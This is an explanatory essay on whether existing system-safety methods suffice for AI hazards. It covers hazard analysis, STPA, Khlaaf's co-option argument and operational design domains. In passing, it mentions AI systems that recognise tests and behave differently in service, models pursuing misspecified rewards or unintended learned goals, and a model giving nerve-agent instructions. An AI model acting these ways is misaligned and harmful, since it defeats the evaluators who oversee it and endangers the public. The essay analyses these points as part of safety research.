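# Whether existing system-safety methods suffice for AI hazards: the safety engineers' claim and the replies

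## What system safety is and what its practitioners claim about AI

System safety is the engineering discipline that identifies, evaluates, eliminates and controls hazards across a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. American aerospace engineers created it in the 1950s for ballistic missiles, Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor and a leading figure in the field, told MIT News. Engineers of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have relied on it since. Some of them now hold that its methods can also deal with the hazards of artificial intelligence, and that people use AI's novelty to excuse weak engineering. Many AI researchers reply that general-purpose models, which developers build for many tasks without listing them in advance, break assumptions behind those methods. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) calls the question an emerging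 crux between people who worry about advanced AI and people who expect humanity to muddle through.

Part of the trouble is that AI researchers and engineers of critical systems mean different things by "safety". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two veterans of software assurance, observe in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that AI researchers use the word for a wide range of harms. Engineers of critical systems use it only for the harm that a system may do to its surroundings.

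### Hazards, risks and losses

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept. Leveson's lecture slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, count not only death, injury and property damage as losses, but also pollution, a failed mission and harm to a company's reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses Leveson's stricter definition, in which a hazard is a state that will lead to an accident when combined with the worst surrounding conditions. This definition is practical because engineers rarely control the weather, the traffic or a user in a hurry, but they can often keep the system out of the hazardous state. It is better still to design the system so that the hazardous state cannot arise, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026; AUC is a common accuracy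 score for classifiers) criticizes AI developers for paying too little attention to this level of design.

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) is an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the race towards superintelligence. In its example, a valve emits steam when a worker opens it, and the loss is the scald. If the chance of a scald is 1 in 10 a year (the essay's numbers are invented), engineers enter it on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence, where they can compare it with, say, a toxic leak at 1 in 10,000.

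The same scheme can, in principle, be applied to a language model. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023), a specialist in the safety of critical infrastructure, considers the hazard of a model whose outputs encode bias that harms some groups more than others. She rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but leaves open how anyone would establish such a figure. Even a well-established figure would not determine whether the risk is acceptable. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and the people exposed to a risk have a stake in the judgement of whether it is unacceptable.

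These definitions don't depend on whether a system does what its makers want. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, and Khlaaf objects to calling it safety because she considers it a kind of system requirement. In her example of a self-driving car, the system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane for its next turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car can meet the first requirement and still cause a crash, so even a perfectly aligned system needs a separate search for the harm it may do while carrying out its task.

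### Random and systematic failure

A random failure is a breakdown from wear or chance. Khlaaf's example is an electromechanical component that malfunctions because of radiation. Engineers can't predict which component will fail next, but by observing enough of them they can measure a failure rate, usually as a mean time between failures, and plan for it.

A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the design or requirements and recurs whenever its conditions recur. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Replacing the computer would not fix it, and under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard she cites, only a change to the design, the documentation or another relevant factor removes the cause of a systematic failure.

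Redundancy, the standard remedy for random failure, does not reduce failures caused by a flaw that every copy shares. If a relief valve sticks shut once in a hundred demands, and engineers add a second valve that sticks equally often but independently of the first, both will stick together only once in ten thousand demands (1/100 × 1/100). But if two computers run the same flawed program, and the conditions that trigger the flaw occur once in a hundred demands, both computers will fail together each time, so the combined failure rate stays at one in a hundred.

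### From broken parts to inadequate control

Engineers developed the older methods of hazard analysis for equipment such as pumps, valves and relays. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a design part by part, list the ways each part can fail, and trace the effects on the rest of the system. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from the event they want to prevent, such as a tank rupture, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must occur together, and add the probabilities, as an approximation, when any one failure would be enough. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), common in the chemical industry, a team walks through the plant's design and asks at each point what would happen if, for example, a pipe had no flow or too much pressure. HAZOP therefore catches deviations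 from intended operation as well as broken parts.

Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old. She argues that they all assume accidents come from component failures, or from deviations that lead to them. Computer control undermined this assumption from the 1970s onwards, because programs do not wear out. Software leads to a loss when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. Most software-related losses originate in the requirements, because the developers assumed something false about the plant or did not foresee one of its states.

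Her main case is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets, and the procedure included warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had tested it again. The two reacted, producing gas and raising the pressure. An automatic protection system then closed, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare where the plant discharged its waste gas. This trapped the gas in the reactor. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

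None of the protection equipment had failed before the vessels finally collapsed, and the control software had not malfunctioned. Its designers had configured it for normal operation, so it gave the operators almost no help during startup and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe. An analyst who considered how each part might break could still have missed the accident.

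Leveson has her own method to promote, but Bloomfield and Rushby, whose field is software, support her diagnosis. They find no accident in the record of modern aircraft that came from a failure to verify that a system met its specification. The problem has always been requirements that did not cover all the hazards. They cite the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The crashes also show how random and systematic failures can combine, because a sensor fault that may well have been random triggered a systematic flaw.

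Leveson's alternative is STAMP, a model that explains accidents as inadequate control of a system's behaviour, whether or not a component fails. Its basic unit is a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team, has a "process model", or picture of the current state of whatever it controls. It issues commands based on that picture, and feedback updates the picture. Safety means enforcing constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Either a stuck valve or a wrong process model can lead to a violation. The operators at Moerdijk thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal for startup. They had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, and they added heat because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly.

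The control loops are arranged in levels. The managers above the operators had not trained them for startup, and the regulators above the managers mostly checked whether the right procedures existed on paper. Analysts apply the model using a method called STPA, in which they look for commands that would be hazardous in some context. In STAMP, Leveson also redefines risk in terms of how well the controls can enforce the constraints, instead of probability and severity.

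### Which methods count as existing

Anyone who says that existing methods suffice for AI has to specify which ones. Leveson calls the assumptions behind HAZOP, fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment incomplete even for plants with conventional control software. She says the same of certification, which assumes that losses come from unreliable components. Her paper mentions AI in only one sentence, where she predicts that it will worsen the difficulties of people who supervise automated controllers.

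Her approach extends the old tools rather than discarding them, and she calls HAZOP very powerful. Her case against the old assumption is better supported than her case for the replacement. She concedes that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning, and her best example covers a single fertiliser plant. But STPA is also an existing method, which aviation, defence and car companies use widely and which has international standards. A sceptic who says "the old methods fail for AI" and an engineer who says "we already have the methods" may both be right, if the sceptic means fault trees and the engineer means STPA.

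Khlaaf makes a similar distinction for AI specifically. She argues that FMEA and FTA do not suit AI-based systems because they were designed around random failures, and she recommends system-level frameworks such as MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. She adds that counting random failures is not a useful way to measure a program's safety, so standards such as DO-178C for airborne software require developers to apply more rigorous methods as the stakes rise.

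Here she grants that machine-learning models fail in novel ways that engineers cannot quantify as they do failures in control and instrumentation systems, which makes it hard to set a tolerable level of risk. She also grants that many techniques for gaining confidence in ordinary code, such as static analysis and formal verification, do not transfer to these models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

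Learned components complicate the shift in focus from parts to systems. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge today's learned components so unreliable that component failure is once again a significant source of trouble. An engineer who adds a learned model to a system therefore has to deal with both a part that often goes wrong and a new set of interactions around it. The model's errors can look random, but engineers cannot assume that two copies of it fail independently, as they do when calculating failure rates for valves.

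### Three versions of the claim

What system safety engineers claim about AI comes in three versions, which people on both sides tend to run together.

**The strong claim** is that existing standards and methods would suffice for AI if somebody enforced them. It is more often an attitude than an argued position, and no system safety engineer seems to have defended it in writing without qualification. *AI Safety Is Just Security Engineering With Extra Steps* (2023), a blog post by a software engineer who had worked in NATO cyber defence, comes closest. It argues that engineers already know how to do security engineering and need only apply it. The post is weak evidence of what safety engineers think, because security engineering protects a system from hostile surroundings, while system safety is about preventing the system from harming what is around it.

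On a mailing list for system safety practitioners in August 2024, Les Chambers complained that AI companies were ignoring 50 years of work on safety-critical processes. Ladkin (2024) replied in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"* by criticising his own colleagues. Of the people he knew in the effort to standardise AI and functional safety, he thought one or perhaps two had any previous experience of AI technology. Many could not tell the adaptive neural networks that NASA has demonstrated in flight control from the technology behind ChatGPT. Ladkin expects new technical standards to govern AI in safety-related systems. The standards bodies ISO and IEC had published a first technical report on the subject that January and were preparing a follow-up specification, which suggests that the old standards were not enough.

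Calls to copy other industries' safeguards also fall short of the strong claim, because someone can think those safeguards necessary without thinking them sufficient. *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), for example, reports that David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, wants AI to have the layered safeguards used in aviation and nuclear power.

**The adaptation claim** is that the safety process applies to AI, but some of its techniques need changes or additions. Most of the engineers who have published on this hold some form of the claim. Habli wants AI safety to "build on, and where appropriate adapt" the established methods. Dobbe offers Leveson's tools as a starting point and says explicitly that they are not a comprehensive fix. Bloomfield and Rushby would keep the process but place as little trust as possible in the learned parts. They would surround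 those parts with simpler guards, some of which engineers can assure to a high standard by conventional methods.

System-safety practitioners disagree about how much their methods have to change for AI. In a webcast announcement, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2026) says that AI brings novel risks but offers an existing method, STPA, as the way to analyse them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) likewise applies the method to the most advanced models. Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, include new methods of hazard analysis in their research agenda.

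Support also comes from outside the profession. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) review 383 papers and conclude that AI safety research naturally extends older work on technological safety. Their evidence is mostly that the topics are similar, with robustness resembling reliability engineering and safe reinforcement learning resembling control theory. This shows that the two fields have similar concerns, but the review does not test whether the older field's methods work on the newer field's systems. On the AI side, *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on a talk at a 2026 technical AI safety conference, adopts Leveson's principle that safety is a property of the whole system.

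**The restriction claim** is that existing methods do apply to AI, and that they show some AI systems should not be used where harm is possible. On this view, if nobody can complete the safety analysis of a system, that is itself a reason not to use it in such settings.

Much of the argument comes from Khlaaf. Developers of general models do not state the conditions and uses for which the model is supposed to work properly, and she says this makes its risks intractable to evaluate. Aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She would therefore require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The notes to a later podcast interview with her, Computer Says Maybe's *Computer Says Kill*, contain a blunter accusation, that the industry is shrinking an established field to rush shoddy technology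 into militaries and infrastructure. Her proposals belong with the adaptation claim, but a regulator who applied them strictly would probably refuse many uses.

The former ExxonMobil engineer writing for MIRI supports the same conclusion but doubts the methods. Khlaaf thinks they work and would rule out some uses, whereas the engineer thinks traditional risk assessment mostly fails to give an answer about the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans. The engineer instead relies on a rule from heavy industry, that mature companies do not begin operations whose safety they cannot guarantee to the required level of confidence.

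AI researchers' general reply is mainly to the strong claim, but it also bears on the adaptation claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that traditional assurance assumes that a system behaves as specified, that analysts have examined all its hazards, and that the justification then stays largely stable until the next design change or certification cycle. Generative and frontier models violate nearly all of these assumptions. Capabilities that no requirement mentions can emerge with scale, further training or the software around a model, and a company that builds a product on a model may not control updates to it. The MIRI essay adds that safety engineers usually have years or decades of historical data and detailed causal models, whereas AI laboratories have benchmarks. Long's version of the reply is that anyone who applies the methods to a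 highly capable system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems about how such systems work.

### The steps of the safety process

The two sides do not dispute the order of the work. It starts, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it, with the scope of the system and its context, moves on to hazards and risks, and ends in a documented argument. Bloomfield and Rushby break the process for traditional critical systems such as flight controls into eight steps, which reduce to five stages:

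1. Engineers draw the system's boundary, describe its environment and state what the system is to do. For an autopilot the environment includes the airframe, the weather, the sensors and the trained pilots.
2. They search for hazards, such as a sudden pitch down that nobody commanded.
3. They decide how rare each dangerous failure must be and write safety requirements to match. For some failures the bar is that nobody expects one in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of a type. They also check that the requirements cover every hazard, and go round again when a remedy creates a new one, as a fire-suppression system can when it fails.
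4. They verify that the specification and the finished system meet those requirements, through analysis, tests or guards that watch the system while it runs. Where they rely on tests, they take for granted that the system behaves in a test as it does in service, which is no longer a safe assumption for AI systems that can recognise a test.
5. They assemble the evidence into a safety case, on which somebody decides whether the system may operate, and they keep monitoring it afterwards.

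Bloomfield and Rushby accept that AI makes this process difficult. They say any system built on machine learning makes the fourth stage harder, because engineers lack strong knowledge of how the system operates in a particular instance. General-purpose models also make the first three stages harder, because their developers do not know in what product or setting the model will be used. Modern aviation handles the fourth stage well, and the accidents it still has arise in the earlier stages.

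## The charge that novelty excuses weak engineering

AI developers may depart from this process because it is hard to apply to their systems. Some safety engineers suspect a worse reason: developers would rather not do the work, and AI's novelty gives them an excuse. Spelled out, the charge has four premises:

1. Engineers of critical systems have methods that find and control hazards.
2. AI developers neglect these methods, or keep the names and drop the content.
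3. They justify this by saying that AI is too new, or too important, for the old rules.
4. The justification fails, because the old methods would work on AI if developers applied them.

Most of the public argument is about neglect of the old methods. Evidence of neglect doesn't show that those methods would have been enough, though the two questions are easy to confuse. A surgeon who doesn't wash her hands is negligent even if nobody yet knows how to perform the operation safely and clean hands wouldn't make it safe.

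### Safety, alignment and doing what somebody wanted

The fullest version of the charge comes from Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. According to the institute, she has led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear plants. She also led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model.

Khlaaf's 2023 paper starts by defining a system requirement as a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' needs or intent. She classes alignment as a requirement because needs and intentions are matters of human value. She thinks that treating alignment as safety has allowed AI developers to "abdicate safety".

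Her lane-change example suggests how this could go wrong in a test. If a developer measures only how often a self-driving car reaches the correct lane for its turn, the car can get a perfect score even if other motorists had to brake.

One reply is that human values include not causing crashes, so a properly aligned car would not cut off other drivers. Khlaaf anticipates this reply, arguing that even a specification written to prevent harm will miss harms its writers did not think of, and that the complexity and scale of AI systems make such gaps more likely. This is a good reason to think alignment isn't sufficient for safety, but a much weaker reason for her further claim that alignment should not count as part of safety at all.

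Some alignment research closely resembles hazard analysis. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives two examples from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing rewards. Some researchers study rewards that fail to capture what the designers wanted, and others study systems that learn a goal that fits their training but makes them behave wrongly in other situations. Acquiring an unintended goal is one route to a hazardous state, so people who look for such routes are identifying hazards, even if they call the work something else.

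Khlaaf's argument about the word "safety" has not prevailed, at least in official British usage. In *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, Rough (2026) defines the term to include alignment with human values. She adds that technical approaches have typically focused on making systems reliable, secure and likely to behave as instructed. Khlaaf would call behaving as instructed a requirement.

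The change can also be explained without blaming anyone. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm, such as "bullying" and "trauma", tend to widen over time and can come to cover new kinds of harm and milder cases of the old kinds. Fearnley and Habli start from the dominant definition of safety in safety science, which covers harm to human health, property and the environment. In AI, "safety" has since widened to cover systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its future. It also now covers milder harms to users' emotional wellbeing.

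Fearnley and Habli attribute much of safety's wider meaning to the technology. The safety rules for a nuclear plant covered a largely closed system with well-understood physical processes and clear thresholds for failure. A chatbot holds open-ended conversations on almost any subject, and can harm people in ways that a reactor can't. Fearnley and Habli see benefits and drawbacks in the wider meaning, but don't say whether it is progress overall. One benefit is that a developer who has to say which harms a safety argument covers will probably write a clearer argument. As a drawback, they report a complaint by John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

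Concept creep is only a partial answer to Khlaaf's charge. It explains why "safety" now covers more harms, but her complaint is that safety assessments now demand less rigour, and covering more harms doesn't justify that. She has also contributed to the creep herself, since her example of a hazard, a language model with biased outputs, falls under what Fearnley and Habli count as creep.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini object more directly to the idea that AI safety belongs to the engineers. They would count research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that calling the field a branch of safety engineering would add nothing to this definition unless it meant that research counts only so far as it uses engineering methods such as hazard identification and risk analysis. That requirement, they say, would exclude a good deal of work, including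 philosophical work on alignment, proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them, and theoretical arguments that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources.

The objection is sound for theory and philosophy. It is weaker for licensing, because Leveson's model of control includes regulators, and a licence is one way for a regulator to enforce a constraint. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are mainly concerned with who belongs to the field, since this affects who gets funding and whom policymakers listen to. Khlaaf asks what evidence a system needs before anyone uses it where it could hurt people. A paper on the philosophy of alignment can be valuable safety research without supplying that evidence.

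### The co-option argument

Khlaaf's complaint about terminology later became a political accusation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over the engineers' language while lowering the engineers' standards, above all in defence. West is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute.

Khlaaf and West begin by asking who decides how safe is safe enough. They take their answer from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only quantify the risk. Elected representatives and regulators should then decide how much of it to tolerate, taking into account what the public values. No such decision has been made for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and safety organisations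 have instead set their own limits, which they justify by citing a race with China and speculative existential risks.

Khlaaf and West call this co-option because AI developers kept the old terms but changed their meanings. In computer security, red-teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect an intruder and respond. AI developers use the word for probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting its safeguards, which engineers would call boundary testing or stress testing. Khlaaf and West say that developers have similarly stripped the term "safety case" of its substance. An official who knows the older meanings may assume that developers have done the work those terms used to describe, and approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

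Before defence engineers accept a system, they traditionally verify that it meets its safety specification and validate that it fulfils its purpose without unacceptable risk where people will use it. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do across a general set of tasks. A commander can infer little from a model's high score on puzzles about how often a targeting tool that relies on that model will misidentify a vehicle.

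Khlaaf and West argue that capability evaluations are nonetheless replacing safety assessments. Their main example is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for military use. The task force took the capability approach and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Little is public about that unit's test methods. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, was more cautious. She warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

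This is decent evidence of which approach officials preferred. It can't show that nobody analysed the hazards of a particular military system, because corporate secrecy and military classification hide much of what goes on, as Khlaaf and West complain. They also assert that proper military procedures would have easily exposed the risks, but they don't work through a case where the procedures did so.

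Capability evaluations are more useful than the argument implies. If a model can give a novice working instructions for a nerve agent, its developer needs to know before release, whatever product the model ends up in. Khlaaf and West answer that misuse is an old problem, seen in nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and they grant that capability evaluations can be constructive when people apply systematic safety thinking to them. The notes to Khlaaf's interview with Computer Says Maybe are harsher, describing the industry's safety benchmarks as a sham whose statistics mean nothing at best and at worst prove that today's language models are unsafe. But a test that can prove a model unsafe is worth running, even though passing it doesn't prove the model safe in settings the test never covered.

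Khlaaf and West's account of motives is the weakest part of their charge. They say that proponents of AI safety are working to speed up the adoption of AI in defence and critical infrastructure. But MIRI, which helped to shape AI safety as a field and is among the groups most worried about existential risk, wants to halt the AI race. Khlaaf and West also cite US Vice President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future, to show how far the AI safety community has moved the meaning of "safety" away from reliable engineering. The example fits badly, because Vance was dismissing safety, and a politician who wants to beat China can do that without being influenced by theories about human extinction.

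Novelty, the excuse in the original charge, plays only a small part in this account. Khlaaf and West accept that engineers must adapt their methods to the hazards of a new technology, and that AI systems fail in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from the ways people do. They therefore agree with much of what AI researchers say about novelty, and take it as a reason for more caution about putting these systems into weapons. This position is close to the restriction claim, and it does not depend on the old methods showing that AI is safe.

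### What developers do in practice

The public evidence on whether developers neglect known practice is patchy and mixed. When Khlaaf surveyed the field in 2023, AI researchers had already tried methods from other disciplines: FMEA, threat modelling from cybersecurity, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. She criticised them for using single techniques without the process that gives them a purpose. Some proposals, for instance, would have ranked the harms of AI systems using schemes such as DREAD, which security specialists use to score vulnerabilities. Such schemes rate attacks on a system rather than harm the system does, and their scores are subjective.

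There was also some structured hazard analysis. Khlaaf describes an earlier adaptation of MIL-STD-882E to language models, with new categories of severity and loss. She built on it but found its list of hazard sources too general for a systematic search and its instructions unclear for models with many applications.

The best evidence here on developers' own policies is Khlaaf and West's reading of the safety frameworks that companies such as Google DeepMind had proposed by early 2025. They found claims that a model would not cause "large-scale catastrophe" or undermine safety measures, with no numerical threshold or definition of the key terms. They also found no demonstration that the companies' targets were well founded, or that their safeguards met those targets given the hazards of actual operation. Companies revise these documents, so the findings may not apply to their current policies.

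Khlaaf's career provides some evidence that AI laboratories have not entirely neglected safety engineering. At OpenAI she developed a framework that compares a model's performance with a risk assessment across several disciplines, and her biography at the AI Now Institute describes it as "now a de facto methodology used across AI labs". A biography published by her employer is limited evidence of what laboratories do, and they may use the method carelessly. But if the description is accurate, the laboratories took at least one of their methods from a safety engineer and did not reject safety engineering on principle.

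Driverless vehicles provide a clearer case of the excuse. *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering* (Chambers, 2025) reproduces an email to the System Safety mailing list from Phil Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Koopman writes that most but not all of the companies that put "multi-ton machines" on public roads have decided that core safety standards are irrelevant because they stifle innovation. He says they dismiss even the standards for their own technology. They can't object that those standards predate it. But Koopman doesn't name the companies or document their reasons in the email.

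In 2026 the argument extended to AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software. After a hack involving OpenAI reached data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Khlaaf told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" well short of the data, according to the AI Now Institute. She may well be right, and if so the incident is evidence of neglect. But her claim is about containment, and even good containment, which keeps an agent out of places it should not enter, does not prevent it from doing harm where its users have given it access.

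Regulators can't rely on well-established duties either. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps, including the definition of acceptable risks, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. Aviation has long had versions of all four, and a government could introduce incident reporting for AI without waiting for a scientific advance. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, still considers frontier AI different from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes, and warns that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. Its members evidently saw no conflict between AI's novelty and their request for long-established safeguards.

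Khlaaf made a similar demand in *Nature* in September 2026. The AI Now Institute summarises her article as a call for AI companies to face the independent oversight and meaningful penalties that apply in aviation and banking. One can support this without believing that the inspectors would have adequate methods.

### Practitioners on whether the old methods would be enough

Safety practitioners disagree about this, and Les Chambers, who has worked with software in control systems for about 50 years, has made complaints on both sides. In August 2024 he wrote angrily to a mailing list that AI companies were ignoring 50 years of work on safety-critical processes. Six months later he told the same list that AI had "blown up" that work. Where an AI system is part of a control system, he wrote, the existing standards do not apply and "need to be binned". Both complaints can be true, since companies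 could be ignoring standards that do not suit these systems.

He argues that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, assumes that engineers can write complete, correct and unambiguous requirements and that people can then test the system against them. Engineers used to test a program's modules first, then its subsystems, then the whole. A learned model has no such hierarchy, only what he calls a "blob of data". In his telling, Tesla's requirements specification is thousands of hours of video, and its final validation is to put a car on the road and count how often the driver has to correct it. The video implies that the car should stop for a child and may drive over a paper bag, but nobody has written this as a requirement that a tester could check. He cannot imagine a credible safety case for such a car, though he would "love to be proved wrong".

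Chambers gives no inside evidence about Tesla, and he switches freely between language models and the video-trained software that steers its cars, the sort of confusion Ladkin had complained about. He also concludes more than his argument supports. If engineers can't write complete requirements for a learned component, they can't certify it in the old way. But they may still be able to put a conventional guard around it, as Bloomfield and Rushby propose, and write complete requirements for the guard. Chambers would rather use one AI to validate another, though he immediately asks who would validate the first.

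Koopman is more reluctant to discard the old practice. In an email mainly about a talk on open-source software, he writes that engineers learned the old lessons "the hard way over decades" and should find out why a new approach would be safe before they rely on it, or they may spend decades learning from accidents again. He extends the point to machine learning. But he does want change. The podcast episode *Just Turn Off All the Computers* introduces his latest book, which aims, according to its subtitle, to reimagine safety engineering for AI in physical systems, with robotaxis as the example.

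This dispute rests on a disagreement about why the existing standards work. In a 2022 paper that Chambers quotes, Koopman and Rolf Johansson say that decades of experience give a reasonable basis for thinking that the standards help, but that nobody knows exactly how, or how much each required activity contributes. Chambers replies that he knows exactly how. He says his clients had to comply with the standards to get paid under contracts worth millions of dollars, so they finally did what the textbooks recommend, including formal requirements, independent testing and careful control of changes.

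This matters for AI because nobody can say which parts of a method will carry over without some idea of which parts made earlier systems safer. If Koopman and Johansson are right, even a company that followed every existing standard could not be sure that it had kept the parts that matter. If Chambers is right, much of the benefit came from making companies behave professionally, and his own argument for discarding the standards is too sweeping. A customer or regulator could still make an AI company pay for independent testing and track every change to its models, but could not get a complete specification of what a model should do from a company that has never had one.

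## Defining the system and its permitted uses

A regulator who makes an AI company pay for independent testing still has to specify what the testers should test, and for what use. Every hazard analysis begins by defining what the system is, where it runs and what it is for. A hazard is a state of the system, so analysts can't list hazards until they have decided what is part of the system and what is part of its surroundings. They also can't identify the worst surrounding conditions until they know where people will use the system.

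The choice of boundary can determine whether analysts find a hazard. In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe discusses software that predicts criminal activity. Analysts who draw the boundary around the model will look for bias in its outputs, and may reduce it. But if the officers acting on the predictions already police some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and developers may retrain the model on those arrests. Analysts will see this loop only if they include the police force and the origin of the data. Dobbe's rule is to draw the boundary wide enough to include the accident-related conditions that designers can partly control. Institutions such as regulators have to deal with the rest.

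A stated purpose narrows the analysis, but a company can't ignore uses outside that purpose if it can foresee them. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about the Chinese word for both safety and security, describes safety as avoiding intolerable harm under a system's intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". One of the road-vehicle standards the paper lists, ISO 21448, covers risks that arise when nothing has broken but the system has reached the limits of its performance or somebody has misused it in a predictable way.

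### Operational design domains

Developers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the automated system should work properly, including the kind of road and the weather. Khlaaf points out that a car that can drive safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm. Its developer can exclude city streets and storms from the ODD.

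The exclusions keep the analysis to a manageable size. Engineers of a highway-only car don't need to study cyclists at junctions, but they must address the hazard that the car leaves its domain, perhaps because fog comes down or the driver switches the system on in a town. Koopman (2025), in the slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, considers a safety case incomplete until it specifies who or what prevents misuse, and who or what takes over when the system leaves its stated environment.

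A fatal crash in 2016 illustrates the danger of stating a system's limits without enforcing them. A Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, near Williston, Florida, when a tractor-trailer drove across the highway. The car did not brake, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers had to stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that both drivers had made errors, but it also faulted the car's design, which let drivers disengage for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against. The system also could not identify a truck crossing its path. Dobbe concludes that there is a choice between two constraints. Either the vision system must detect predictable scenes such as a crossing truck, or the car must restrict its use to situations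 where its errors can't create a hazard. The second constraint amounts to an ODD that the car enforces, so that safety no longer depends on the driver reading and obeying the manual.

### An operational domain for any AI system

In her 2023 paper, Khlaaf extends the ODD from cars to AI systems in general. She replaces roads and weather with five categories:

- Application: the field in which people use the system. Her 17 examples include human health, law, and marketing.
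- Users and agents: everyone with a part in the system, including the people whose data it uses and the people who label that data. She divides the "human in the loop" into nine possible roles, because developers often leave unclear what that person is supposed to do. One of the roles is "warm body".
- Vector: the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data, the model or the user interface.
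- Protected characteristics: traits such as race, age, disability and language, because many known harms of AI fall mostly on particular groups.
- Assets: what the organisation could lose, such as data, money, equipment or staff.

Assessors first choose an application and a level of detail, such as the system's design or its operation. They then consider what hazards could arise from the ways the categories interact. Each hazard gets an entry with a field for every category. One of Khlaaf's sample entries covers a skin-cancer classifier whose training data omits or underrepresents some groups. The application is human health, the vector is the training data, and the protected characteristic is race, because the classifier may miss cancers on darker skin. She rates the severity as critical and the frequency as probable. The assessors then propose remedies, which become safety requirements,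 and rate the hazard again. They repeat this until no undesirable risk remains.

Another sample entry shows why she includes so many people. A worker who labels data for a marketing system has to read material promoting hate crimes against people of the worker's own gender identity. The possible effects include long-term mental illness. A developer who looked only at the model's outputs would miss this hazard.

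Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each application, even where the same risk appears in several, because the risk's sources and consequences may differ. She compares this with aircraft type certification, which covers one design at a time, and concludes that it would be unproductive and contrary to established practice to assume that somebody must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task. A hospital, for example, can start by assessing the model for its own task.

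The comparison works well for the hospital, but an aircraft's design limits its use much more tightly than a model's design does, because new instructions can be enough to put a model to a different use. A change from one AI application to another is also harder to detect than rain. If a customer asks a retailer's chatbot whether a face cream is safe during pregnancy, the conversation has moved from marketing into health, perhaps without anyone at the retailer noticing.

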